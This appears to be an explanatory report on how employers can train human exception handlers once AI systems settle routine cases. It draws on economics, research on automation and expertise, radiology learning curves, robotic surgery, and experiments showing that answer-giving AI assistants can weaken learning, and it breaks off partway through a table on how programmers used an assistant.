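# Training human exception handlers when AI does the routine work

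## Why exception handlers used to come from routine work

An exception handler decides the cases that an AI system cannot settle or has no authority to settle, and is accountable for the result. Insurers, hospitals, banks and airlines employ many such people under titles such as claims assessor, consultant, credit officer and captain. Most of them learned to decide hard cases by first doing easy ones, often for years. AI now does a growing share of the easy ones. Employers that use AI this way still need people who can take over where the system stops, but they are losing the usual way of training them. Evidence on what to do instead comes mainly from economics and from aviation, radiology, military maintenance, surgery and software, five fields where versions of the problem often predate current AI.

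An exception is a case that the AI system passes to a person because the system cannot settle the case or is not allowed to. In insurance, examples might include a house fire claim whose photographs contradict the written account, or a clear claim so large that company rules require a human signature. An ordinary case is one that an established procedure settles, and AI now handles most of these. As AI systems improve, some exceptions become ordinary cases. A claim that the system settles wrongly and never passes on is not an exception in this sense. Someone should find such errors, but that is checking, a related job with its own difficulties.

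Apprenticeship tasks are the ordinary cases that juniors handled while they learned, along with supporting work such as collecting documents and drafting letters. Much of what they learned was tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words and which others pick up by working alongside them.

In an invented example, an insurer receives 400,000 claims a year. Its AI system settles 95 per cent of them (380,000) and passes the remaining 20,000 to people as exceptions. Each exception takes a qualified handler one hour. A handler has 1,250 case-hours a year, the hours left for deciding cases after leave, meetings and other duties. The insurer therefore needs 20,000 ÷ 1,250 = 16 handlers, with no spare capacity for sickness, busy months or trainees.

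### Easy problems below, hard problems above

Firms separated easy cases from hard ones long before AI. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) gives the standard economic explanation. Workers face problems of varying difficulty and must spend effort to learn the answers. If everyone learned everything, each person would rarely use much of what they knew. Sending every problem straight to the right specialist would avoid that waste, but someone would first have to find out who that specialist was, which also takes effort. A hierarchy avoids both difficulties. Production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and try every problem first. They pass the ones they can't solve to specialised problem solvers, who learn the exceptional or harder ones and can use that rarely needed knowledge on problems from many workers.

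Managers have long called this arrangement management by exception. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, quote Alfred Sloan, once head of General Motors, describing his day in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." They add AI to Garicano's hierarchy. When AI agents know about as much as the workers at the bottom, some people who would have done routine work move into problem solving. When the agents know as much as the solvers, the least expert solvers return to routine work. The invented insurer is in the first situation. The model leaves aside how people become able to solve hard problems, because it takes each person's knowledge as given.

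Garicano's hierarchy likewise describes a division of labour at one moment, and it does not require solvers to have been production workers. In actual firms, however, solvers usually rose from production work, because their job takes tacit knowledge. If they could write down what they know, a firm could hire clever outsiders, give them a manual and start them at the top. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi to explain that an apprentice who watches and imitates a master picks up rules the master could not have stated. His example is investment banking, where filling in financial models and verifying documents are largely standard procedures. Turning the results into advice takes judgement about which model suits the deal, what looks odd although it has passed the standard checks, and when to depart from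 the usual method. A junior who does the standard part alongside a senior sees the senior apply that judgement to material the junior already knows.

Garicano and Rayo write in *Training in the Age of AI* that juniors also cover the cost of their training by doing menial tasks. Rayo, an economist at the Kellogg School of Management, told Kellogg Insight (2026) that economies very commonly rely on apprenticeship-like systems to pass skills from one generation to the next.

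It is less clear how much juniors learned from handling many cases and how much from sitting near people who knew more. Emanuel and colleagues, whom Ide cites, studied office closures and a later return to the office at a large American company. They found that younger software engineers received more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they sat with experienced colleagues. This is good evidence that sitting near experts helps, but it does not show whether the juniors also needed the routine work. Ide's basic model does not address the question, because it assumes that every routine task gives a novice the same access to the expert's knowledge. He relaxes this assumption in an extension. If juniors learned mostly from sitting beside experts, employers could keep seating them together while AI did the routine cases, but if they learned mostly from the cases, employers would have to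 find a substitute for that work.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic argument that people learn to handle exceptions by doing routine work comes from industrial control rooms. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck, when computers were taking over moment-to-moment control of both plants and aircraft. Most later writing on the subject starts from this paper.

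She began with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and inefficient, and so tries to remove them from the system. The operator is left with the tasks the designer cannot think how to automate. These form "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and the designer may have given little thought to helping anyone perform them. The insurer's 20,000 exceptions are likewise what was left after automation. Nobody chose them to make a sensible job, let alone a sensible course of instruction.

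Bainbridge next considered what taking over from an automatic controller demands. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly in a few actions, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. This skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time watching an automatic controller may now be an inexperienced one. The operator also has to take over when something is probably wrong with the plant. The situation calls for unusual actions, and it is hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from the operator's own clumsy correction. Bainbridge concluded that the person who takes over needs to be more skilled than average, and less busy.

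Diagnosis has a similar difficulty, and this part of the argument is the most relevant to office work. Operators can devise a response to an unfamiliar situation only if they know the process well. People retrieve this knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and Bainbridge held that they develop it only by using it and getting feedback about whether it worked. Trainees who learn the theory in a classroom, without suitable practical exercises, will probably not understand much of it, since they have no framework that gives it meaning, and will soon forget it. Written procedures cannot replace this knowledge, because no set of procedures covers every possibility. Bainbridge found it ironic that firms train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

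If knowledge comes from use, it matters when someone joined. Former manual operators supervised the first automated plants. Bainbridge reported "some concern" that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. Employers can easily miss this problem because supervision appears to work in the early years of automation. Bainbridge also pointed out that it doesn't help for an unskilled monitor to call a more senior colleague if that colleague has had no practice either.

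Finally, she argues that operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of experience controlling the process and thinking about it as part of their normal work, while operators who almost never have to intervene get none. So the most successful automated systems, those that rarely require human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

Employers may have an incentive to let their staff's checking skills decline as automation improves. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation in which staff and an automated checker both look for errors. The organisation knows that skill fades and decides how much practice to pay for. As the checker improves, extra human skill catches fewer additional errors while the checker is running, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their numerical illustration, an organisation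 with the most informative checker catches 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works, but 21.5 per cent at the moment it fails. With the least informative checker, the figures are 86.8 and 75.0 per cent. The organisation with the better checker knowingly accepts the weaker human backup, and its expected costs are still lower overall.

These figures depend on the parameters Gan and Gan chose, and they concern checking, which is a different task from deciding exceptions. The result also depends on the tool replacing human skill, and Gan and Gan acknowledge that some tools make expert interpretation more valuable. They cite evidence of weaker unaided performance under routine automation in colonoscopy and aviation, but say that neither body of evidence isolates the mechanism in their model. Bainbridge likewise had experiments on operators to support only some steps of her reasoning, and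 her remark about later generations was a forecast.

Some of Bainbridge's argument also applies only to the control room. Manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, and someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic controller can't do that. A claims handler can usually open the file, read it and come back after lunch. Bainbridge herself ended by remarking that people who are not under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. But her claims that knowledge grows only through use and feedback, and that automation leaves people with an arbitrary collection of tasks, don't depend on time pressure.

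### Losing a skill and never having it

Bainbridge's argument contains two problems. Skill decay is the loss of a skill through lack of use, as happens to the former manual operator who now watches a screen. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it, as happens to that operator's successor. The commentary *AI In Dental Education*, which credits a *Nature Medicine* article for its terms, makes the same distinction for clinicians. It uses "deskilling" for the erosion of competence in experienced clinicians and "never-skilling" for trainees who fail to develop it because AI performs too much of the underlying reasoning. It adds a third danger, mis-skilling, in which people learn faulty reasoning by uncritically accepting wrong answers from AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, which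 carry out multi-step work with little supervision. It covers both experts who come to rely too heavily on the agent and users who may never develop the foundational skills.

In Gan and Gan's accounting, an organisation's future capacity to check work equals what remains of its present capacity plus what new practice and training add. Skill decay reduces the first quantity. Never-skilling leaves the second close to zero, so capacity would shrink as staff retired even if their skills never faded.

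An employer can test for decay by comparing a handler's performance with the same handler's earlier results. A person who never had the skill has no earlier results, and may do well for years with the AI system switched on. The remedies may also differ. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if management found that laughable, giving them practice on a simulator. A short period of hands-on work is a plausible way to keep up a skill, but it is much less obvious that it would create the skill in someone who had never run the plant.

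At the invented insurer, the second problem is more pressing. Each of its sixteen handlers decides 1,250 exceptions a year, so they get far more practice than an operator who waits months for an alarm. Their skills could decay in rare kinds of exception, which one person meets only every few years, and in ordinary claims, which they no longer handle but would have to if the AI system failed. But when one of the sixteen retires, the insurer has no junior who has spent years settling ordinary claims and is ready to take over. It could start a newcomer directly on exceptions. With 1,250 a year and prompt feedback, the newcomer would get a great deal of the practice Bainbridge thought indispensable. Whether that would be enough depends on whether a person can learn to judge an odd claim without having seen several thousand normal ones.

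## How large volumes of ordinary cases build expert judgement

Psychologists explain the quick judgement of experienced people mainly through memory, and their standard example is chess. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters generally identified the most promising moves rapidly, while mediocre players often never considered the best ones. William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed in 1973 that masters do this by chunking, or remembering several items as one familiar group. A beginner looking at a castled king has to keep track of a king, a rook and three pawns, while a master sees a single pattern. Chase and Simon showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it. Masters did far better than beginners when the position came from a real game, but lost nearly all of that advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Their advantage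 therefore comes from having seen a great many games rather than from better memory in general. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) cites Chase and Simon's estimate that a master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and adds that strong players need about a decade of serious play to learn them.

Gordon Logan's instance theory (1988) explains why repetition makes people faster. Logan proposed that memory keeps a separate trace of each time a person dealt with a case. When a new case comes up, the person starts working out the answer by rule while also trying to recall earlier answers, and uses whichever answer comes first. A beginner has few traces, so the rule is faster. After hundreds of similar cases, at least one trace is likely to come back quickly enough for the person to answer from memory. Logan tested the theory with alphabet arithmetic, in which people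 judge whether statements such as A + 2 = C are true. They count through the alphabet at first, and after enough practice they remember the answers. On this theory, the gains are large at first and then shrink, and people become quick only at the kinds of case they have met.

Exposure also makes people better at picking out the telling features of an image or a sound, often without any rule they could write down. This is called perceptual learning, and *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* describes a direct way of using it. In its first experiment, novices judged whether each of 200 different hip X-rays showed a fracture, all in a single session. After each mistake they saw the same image again, with arrows pointing to the fracture if there was one. A junior in a hospital might wait months to get feedback on 200 hip X-rays.

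### Why recognition helps with unfamiliar cases

Klein's own research suggests how people use such a store of cases when a decision is difficult. In the 1980s he and two colleagues studied commanders of firefighting companies, who have to act under time pressure and with poor information. The commanders usually thought of only one option, although the researchers had expected them to compare two. They recognised the type of fire, which brought a plausible action to mind, and then imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work in that building. If they found a flaw they adjusted the action, and if they could not easily adjust it they moved on to the next most plausible one. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. The commanders had built up their patterns over more than ten years, partly from real fires and partly from fires they had imagined or discussed with colleagues.

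Many exceptions fit no familiar pattern, but researchers who disagree about how much of expert judgement is recognition still give past cases a role in unfamiliar situations. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, defend a model by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus in which experts in familiar situations act without deliberating. In their view, intuition includes an immediate sense that something has started to go wrong or that a familiar situation has become novel. The psychologist Fernand Gobet objects that this model badly underestimates analysis and search, but he holds that stored patterns limit the expert's search to a few promising lines. Kahneman and Klein also count the ability to recognise an anomaly as a mark of real expertise.

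An AI system somewhat changes the value of knowing what ordinary cases look like. A claims handler who receives a file from the system already knows that something about it is unusual, but usually has to find out which detail is unusual and whether it matters. Most of the details are ordinary even in a strange file. A handler who has seen only exceptions has no way to tell, for example, that builders' quotes for water damage often arrive before the assessor's visit, and may waste an hour investigating one that did.

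### Two conditions, and a claims desk

Experience does not always produce good judgement, and Kahneman and Klein wrote their article to settle when it does. Klein admired experts, while Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how often intuitive judgement goes wrong. They agreed that intuition is recognition, and that it should therefore be trusted only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things a person can observe and what happens afterwards. The person must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus among researchers since the 1990s that expertise in decisions emerges only under identifiable conditions.

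A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker is one example, because good players reliably find better bets although they lose many hands. Long-range political forecasting lacks that regularity, and experienced experts do no better at it than attentive newspaper readers. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them himself.

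When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt strongly that he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate. For employers, the lesson is that a handler's confidence is poor evidence of skill.

Insurance work does fairly well on these tests overall. In a 1992 review summarised by Kahneman and Klein, James Shanteau listed insurance analysts, livestock judges, test pilots and accountants among the occupations where experts perform well, and stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors among those where they perform badly. Auditors were on both lists. They may be expert with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much weaker with soft signs such as those of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated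 expertise and believe it is the rule in professional work. So it makes more sense to test the parts of a job than the whole.

A handler at the invented insurer who estimates repair costs works in a regular environment, since burst pipes in small kitchens cost roughly the same to repair. The builder's invoice arrives within weeks, and the handler can compare it with the estimate. Handlers can also learn to decide whether a policy covers the damage, provided that senior colleagues review some of their decisions or customers appeal. Fraud is harder to learn to detect because the cues are weaker and handlers usually do not find out when they have paid a fraudster. If a suspicious handler questions a customer harshly and the customer gives up, the handler may take that as proof of fraud, though an honest customer might have done the same. This is a version of the typhoid doctor's mistake. A handler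 could make such decisions for twenty years and gain a lot of confidence but little skill.

Kahneman and Klein's discussion of when algorithms should replace people also bears on which ordinary cases matter for training. Algorithms significantly outperform people in two situations. When the cues are weak, people miss faint regularities and apply the ones they know inconsistently. When the cues are very strong, the task is almost perfectly predictable and people fail only through lapses of attention. Their example of weak cues is approving personal loans, because few borrowers default. Algorithms have largely taken over that work, which Kahneman and Klein judge an unequivocal improvement because decisions are fairer, faster and cheaper. A junior loan officer probably learned less from those approvals than the bank supposed. A junior learns an almost perfectly predictable task quickly, and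 most later repetitions add little skill at that task.

### What beginners learn from normal cases

Handling many predictable cases may still help people judge unpredictable ones. They learn what normal looks like and how much it varies. They also learn base rates, meaning how often each kind of case turns up, such as that most claims with a missing receipt are honest. Parts of the job become fluent, which frees attention. A junior who still has to look up how an excess works is less likely to notice that the dates on two letters conflict. This last point follows from the general finding that deliberate reasoning draws on limited attention, rather than from measurements of claims handlers.

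Ordinary cases also give a beginner many quick corrections. Suppose a junior at the invented insurer took ten minutes to settle an ordinary claim. In 1,250 case-hours a year, the junior would settle 7,500 claims, six times the number of exceptions a handler decides in the same time. If a supervisor corrected one decision in twenty, the junior would receive 375 corrections.

Radiology offers the best measurements of this kind of learning, because radiologists make many similar decisions and hospitals later find out who was ill. Most of these measurements come from screening mammograms, which are breast X-rays of women without symptoms. A radiologist who sees something doubtful recalls the woman for more tests. Researchers measure accuracy by sensitivity, the share of abnormal cases that radiologists call abnormal, and specificity, the share of normal cases that they call normal. Only about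 five women in a thousand turn out to have cancer, so almost everything a radiologist sees in screening is normal.

Miglioretti, Gard and colleagues (2009), in *When Radiologists Perform Best*, followed 231 radiologists in the United States who read 1,599,610 screening mammograms between 1996 and 2005. They grouped the readings by the radiologist's years in practice and adjusted for differences between patients and between radiologists. Among radiologists without a fellowship in breast imaging (extra specialist training after residency), the odds of a false alarm fell by 11 to 15 per cent a year during the first three years of practice, while sensitivity did not measurably fall. These radiologists recalled 33 women for every cancer they found in their first year, compared with 24 for those with three years of experience and 19 for those with twenty. Almost two-thirds of the total improvement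 came in the early years, roughly as instance theory predicts.

The radiologists improved mainly by learning not to flag normal mammograms. Other comparisons show the same pattern. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (Molins, Macià and colleagues, 2008) compared 21 radiologists who read mammograms routinely with seven readers who did not. All of them read the same 200 mammograms, 30 of which came from women with cancer. Both groups found roughly 85 per cent of the cancers, but the routine readers correctly cleared 66 per cent of the healthy women, against 56 per cent for the others. *Image interpretation performance* tracked radiography students from entry to graduation and found an average gain in accuracy of 16 per cent, made up of a 27 per cent gain in specificity and only 5 per cent in sensitivity. Both studies were small, and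 the students had lectures as well as cases.

Feedback may explain part of this. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman can learn within weeks that the alarm was false, if the clinic passes the result on. News of a missed cancer may take a year or more to arrive, and may go to another doctor.

The evidence on experience is correlational, because none of these studies assigned radiologists at random to read more or fewer images. Radiologists who stay in the job for years also attend courses, talk to colleagues and see their audit results, any of which might account for the gain. *Accuracy of screening mammography interpretation by characteristics of radiologists* (2004) reports no evidence that radiologists with greater volume or experience perform better. It suggests that experience may only shift the threshold at which a radiologist calls a mammogram positive, and concludes that higher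 volume requirements are unlikely to help much. AuntMinnieEurope's *Is there a sweet spot for mammography volume?* describes later Norwegian research that put the best range at 4,000 to 10,000 mammograms a year. Several European programmes recommend at least 5,000, a figure that rested only on expert opinion.

These results are easier to reconcile if most of the learning happens early. A study comparing established radiologists would then mostly include people who have already learned what volume can teach them, and would find little difference. Established radiologists also adapt quickly. Walter, in *Is there a learning curve associated with interpreting DBT exams?*, reports that when radiologists switched to digital breast tomosynthesis, which produces a three-dimensional mammogram, their recall rates fell within the first 400 examinations and stayed low. They probably carried over most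 of what they already knew about normal breasts.

Miglioretti and colleagues found that radiologists with a fellowship in breast imaging had no learning curve and reached desirable performance in their first year of practice. The doctors who choose such fellowships, or whom hospitals select for them, may have been better to begin with. Fellows also read a great many mammograms under supervision, so a fellowship mostly concentrates the routine cases and adds teaching. The finding may still encourage employers whose AI does the ordinary cases, since it suggests that concentrated training can replace years of routine work, but it does not show that trainees can do without the cases.

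### How the mix of practice cases changes judgement

Experiments with practice sets give firmer evidence, because researchers can decide which cases each participant sees. These experiments have mainly varied prevalence, the share of abnormal cases in the set. Employers face a similar choice when AI takes the normal cases and leaves newcomers with the exceptions, as would happen to radiology trainees if AI read the normal scans.

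Pusic and colleagues trained emergency-medicine residents on sets of X-rays with different shares of abnormal images. Residents who practised on mostly abnormal images became more sensitive, and those who practised on mostly normal ones became more specific. *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example* (Boutis, Cano and colleagues, 2016), which Pusic co-wrote, describes the best mix in that earlier work as 50 to 70 per cent abnormal. Sets with more normal images led to more missed fractures.

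van Geel, Kok and colleagues (2019), in *Chest X-ray evaluation training*, repeated the test with complete beginners. They randomly assigned 103 third-year medical students in Maastricht, none of whom had had formal training in reading chest X-rays, to four groups. Every student practised on 20 images and watched a 23-minute video lecture. Twelve of the practice images were the same for everyone. The other eight were all abnormal for 50 of the students and all normal for the other 53, which gave sets with either 70 or 30 per cent abnormal images. In all, 43 students practised before the lecture and 60 afterwards. After each image the students learned whether it was normal and, if not, what the diagnosis was. Then, after a five-minute break, they all took the same test of 20 new images, 12 of them normal, without feedback.

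| Practice set | Order | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% abnormal | Practice first | 97.5% | 52.5% | 53.8% |
| 30% abnormal | Practice first | 89.1% | 65.2% | 48.9% |
| 70% abnormal | Lecture first | 96.7% | 58.3% | 52.9% |
| 30% abnormal | Lecture first | 89.6% | 72.8% | 52.5% |

Students who practised on mostly abnormal images missed almost none of the abnormal images in the test, but on average they called about five of the twelve normal images abnormal. Those who practised on mostly normal images made between three and four such errors, and missed a little under one of the eight abnormal images. Changing eight of the 20 practice images was enough to produce this difference.

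It is less clear that either group was better at telling normal cases from abnormal ones. Psychologists measure this ability with a statistic called d′ (d-prime), which separates it from how readily a person says "abnormal". Calculated roughly from the group averages, d′ was about 2.0 for the mostly abnormal sets and 1.8 for the mostly normal ones, a small difference, and the share of correct diagnoses did not differ significantly. The practice set seems mainly to have changed the students' expectations, and so their threshold for calling a case abnormal. This may reassure employers, because a threshold is probably easier to reset than a skill is to build. But van Geel and colleagues tested the students within minutes, so the experiment cannot show how long the effect lasts or whether real work would weaken it.

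Training aimed at abnormalities can have a similar effect on qualified people. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists read one test set with immediate feedback and then a second set. Their sensitivity was 11.4 per cent higher on the second set, but specificity was 18.5 per cent lower. The two sets contained different mammograms, so some of the change may come from the images rather than the training.

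A newcomer who learned only on exceptions would have an even more lopsided practice set than any of these students had. Going by the experiments, they would be good at finding something wrong with a claim but bad at recognizing when a strange-looking claim is valid.

Learners can also get more out of some normal cases than others. Boutis and colleagues collected 234 X-rays of children's ankles, in about the proportions found in an emergency department, and asked 130 people, from medical students to radiologists, to judge at least 50 each. The participants were right on 76.2 per cent of the normal images and 52.2 per cent of the abnormal ones, but some normal images were among the hardest of all. These tended to come from younger children, whose bones are still forming in separate pieces that resemble fractures, or from children with tenderness at the outer ankle. The participants were no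 surer of their answers on normal images than on abnormal ones. Boutis and colleagues recommend a high share of normal images for novices. People with more expertise could use mostly abnormal images with "a sprinkling of difficult normal cases".

In insurance, a difficult normal case might be a claim from an innocent family whose house burned down two weeks after they bought the policy. An AI system would probably pass that claim to a person, so handlers will see some difficult normal cases among their exceptions. The insurer could save these cases for teaching.

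### When more cases stop helping

Anders Ericsson, the psychologist best known for the idea of deliberate practice, doubted that ordinary work teaches people much after an initial period. As Rousse and Scapini summarise it, deliberate practice is effortful training that aims at specific aspects of performance, with guided feedback. Ericsson argued that most people at work improve until their performance is acceptable and then let it become automatic. After that, more hours add experience but little skill, because people can no longer easily change what they do without thinking. The attention that fluency frees therefore helps only if the person uses it to work on something harder, and a junior with a queue of identical claims may let their mind wander instead. Rousse and Scapini, who see less conflict between Ericsson and the Dreyfus model than others do, say that experts who want to keep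 learning deliberately make their work effortful again.

Ericsson's best-known evidence, a 1993 study of violinists at a Berlin academy, is also correlational. The better violinists had spent more hours practising alone, but talented people may practise more because their practice goes well. Kahneman and Klein add that talent surely matters, since not every dedicated chess player becomes a grandmaster.

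Research on doctors supports the claim that years of practice alone do not bring improvement. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) reviewed 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with their years in practice or their age. In just over half, performance declined with experience on every measure. Only one found improvement on every measure. However, the review is limited as evidence about judgement, because many of the evaluations tested whether doctors knew or followed current guidelines, which had changed since older doctors trained. Most compared older and younger doctors at one time, so they could not separate the effect of experience from the effect of training in another era. They also did not test difficult or unusual cases, where long experience might help most.

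Mammography offers some clues to what keeps people improving. Buist, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Radiologists’ Diagnostic Work-up Volume on Interpretive Performance*, studied radiologists who did the follow-up tests on women they had recalled themselves. Those who did more of this found more of the cancers but also raised more false alarms. In an earlier study, reported in Contemporary OB/GYN's *More screening lowers false positive mammography rate*, radiologists whose work consisted more heavily of screening found fewer cancers. A large volume of ordinary cases did not make up for a lack of difficult ones. Miglioretti told AuntMinnie, in *Defining mammography skill depends on how it's measured*, that the best way for a radiologist to improve may be to get a second opinion from colleagues or to work up their own findings through biopsy. Again, the work was not assigned at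 random, and keener radiologists may seek out more follow-ups.

### Which ordinary cases were worth doing

Some of the 7,500 claims that a junior once settled in a year taught much more than others. The junior learned most from the early claims of each type, from claims that differed from the last one in an important way, and from those where someone later said whether the decision was right. To learn from a claim, the junior also had to commit to a decision before hearing the answer, as the students in Maastricht did. The four-hundredth cracked windscreen taught little. A refusal whose outcome nobody checked also taught little, and may have done harm by making the junior more confident. Copying figures from one form to another taught almost nothing about claims, although it may have paid the junior's salary and kept the junior near someone worth listening to.

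On this reading, AI that takes over ordinary claims removes a lot of labour and a much smaller amount of teaching, which the employer has to replace. Trainers can teach this in less time than daily work did. The hip X-ray experiment did so with images, and Sherlock, a simulator for US Air Force electronics technicians, did so with equipment faults. A newcomer at the insurer could start on exceptions and also decide a weekly batch of old ordinary claims whose outcomes the insurer knows. The batch should include some honest claims that look suspicious.

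We can still only guess how many such claims the newcomer would need. The experiments that controlled the mix of cases lasted less than an afternoon and used a few dozen images, while the studies that followed people for years could not control which cases people saw. In mammography, radiologists learned fastest in their first three years, but they were already qualified doctors who had finished a residency. No comparable study has measured how quickly claims handlers learn.

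## What novices lose and gain when AI does the work with them or for them

A newcomer at the invented insurer who learns on exceptions and old claims will probably have an AI assistant. What the newcomer learns depends largely on the assistant's role. An assistant acting as a doer completes the whole task without the novice. An answer-giver gives the novice a finished answer to accept, edit or reject. A coach offers explanations, hints or corrections while the novice produces the answer.

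Suppose a customer claims for a ceiling that came down after a leak. If the AI system is a doer, it pays the claim overnight, and the junior makes no attempt and gets no feedback. If it is an answer-giver, the junior opens the file, finds a recommended payment of £2,300 with a paragraph of reasons, and only decides whether to agree. Because the recommendation is usually right, the junior rarely finds out what figure they would have reached alone or how far out it would have been. If the system is a coach, the junior writes down a figure first, and the system then points out that it leaves out the cost of drying the joists. The junior learns of the mistake within a minute, whereas without AI the correction might have come weeks later with the builder's invoice.

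The same product can play any of these roles. A chat assistant gives an answer to someone who asks for one and an explanation to someone who asks why. An experiment that compares people who have AI with people who don't therefore combines several ways of learning, which accounts for some of the apparent disagreement between studies.

### When the novice has nothing to do

The best evidence on novices who lose most of the work comes from surgery, though it involves a robot controlled by a surgeon rather than AI. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Matt Beane of the University of California, Santa Barbara, spent two years comparing how residents, the junior doctors training as surgeons, learned robotic and traditional open surgery at five sites. He also interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 other teaching hospitals.

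An open operation needs more than one pair of hands, so a resident is useful from the start and takes on more of the operation over the years. Beane found that this arrangement worked well. In robotic surgery, the surgeon controls the instruments from a console and can do nearly everything alone, so residents had a much smaller part. "Residents get ten to twenty times less practice," Beane told UC Santa Barbara. He reported in *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery*, an article for The Conversation, that only a minority found an effective way round the problem.

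These residents' experience bears on whether juniors learn more from the cases or from being around experts. They still had experts to watch, but for most of them watching was not enough. That may be more true of manual skills than of desk work, where a senior can explain more of what they are doing.

The minority learned by bending the rules. In a talk that Amara transcribed, Beane described residents who took up robotic surgery in medical school, at the expense of their general education. They spent hundreds of extra hours with simulators and recordings of operations, although they were supposed to learn in the operating theatre. They also found ways to struggle through parts of live operations with little expert supervision. Beane calls this shadow learning, and he wrote in an article for the American Association for Physician Leadership that people do it out of sight and organisations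 tolerate it because it gets results.

His evidence comes from observation and interviews, and the residents who taught themselves may have been the most determined to begin with. Still, it shows fairly clearly what happens when an employer removes the practice and puts nothing in its place. A few people teach themselves, to the detriment of their wider training and possibly of patients, and the employer doesn't know how they did it. An insurer could offer the recordings and the extra hours openly, but it should be more careful about letting novices struggle unsupervised.

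### Answers on request

In offices and schools, novices often still do the task themselves, but AI gives them the answer. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested the effect of this on nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. About fifty classes each had four 90-minute maths sessions in the autumn term of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

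The classes differed only in what students could use during practice. One group of classes had books and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat assistant much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. Its instructions also included the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes teachers expected.

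During practice, students with only books and notes scored 28 per cent on average. Students with GPT Base scored 14 points (48 per cent) higher, and those with GPT Tutor scored 36 points (127 per cent) higher. In the exam, where nobody had help, students who had practised with books and notes averaged 32 per cent. Those who had practised with GPT Base scored 5 points (17 per cent) lower. That is about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread. Students who had practised with GPT Tutor did about as well as those who had used books and notes. GPT Tutor's hints prevented the harm, but the higher practice scores brought no detectable gain in the exam.

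The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" When Bastani and colleagues asked it this ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51 per cent of the time. Its wrong answers do not seem to be the main cause of the students' losses in the exam. Most of its mistakes were errors of logic, and the losses were not clearly larger on problems where it made those errors more often. The researchers think students did worse mainly because they relied on the assistant instead of working the problems out. If they are right, a more accurate model would not remove the harm, since students would have even less reason to check its answers.

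Students who had used GPT Base did not believe they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. Employers should therefore not put much weight on trainees' own opinions of whether an AI tool helps them learn.

Experienced adults can lose out in a similar way. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers, most of whom had more than four years' experience. None had used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two Trio tasks as fast as they could, using written instructions and web search. A random half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

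The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50 per cent with the assistant and 67 per cent without it, although 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The group with the assistant was not significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without the assistant ran out of time.

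Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to find out why. The typical programmer with the assistant ran into one error during the tasks, compared with three for the typical programmer without it. Some of the extra errors came from misunderstanding Trio, and people had to learn how it works to fix them. The largest gap in the quiz was on debugging, though the breakdown by type of question was exploratory and so is weaker evidence than the overall result. Still, debugging is probably the closest thing in these experiments to handling an exception, because the programmer has to work out why something went wrong.

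The recordings also showed that people used the assistant very differently.

| What they did with the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
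| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

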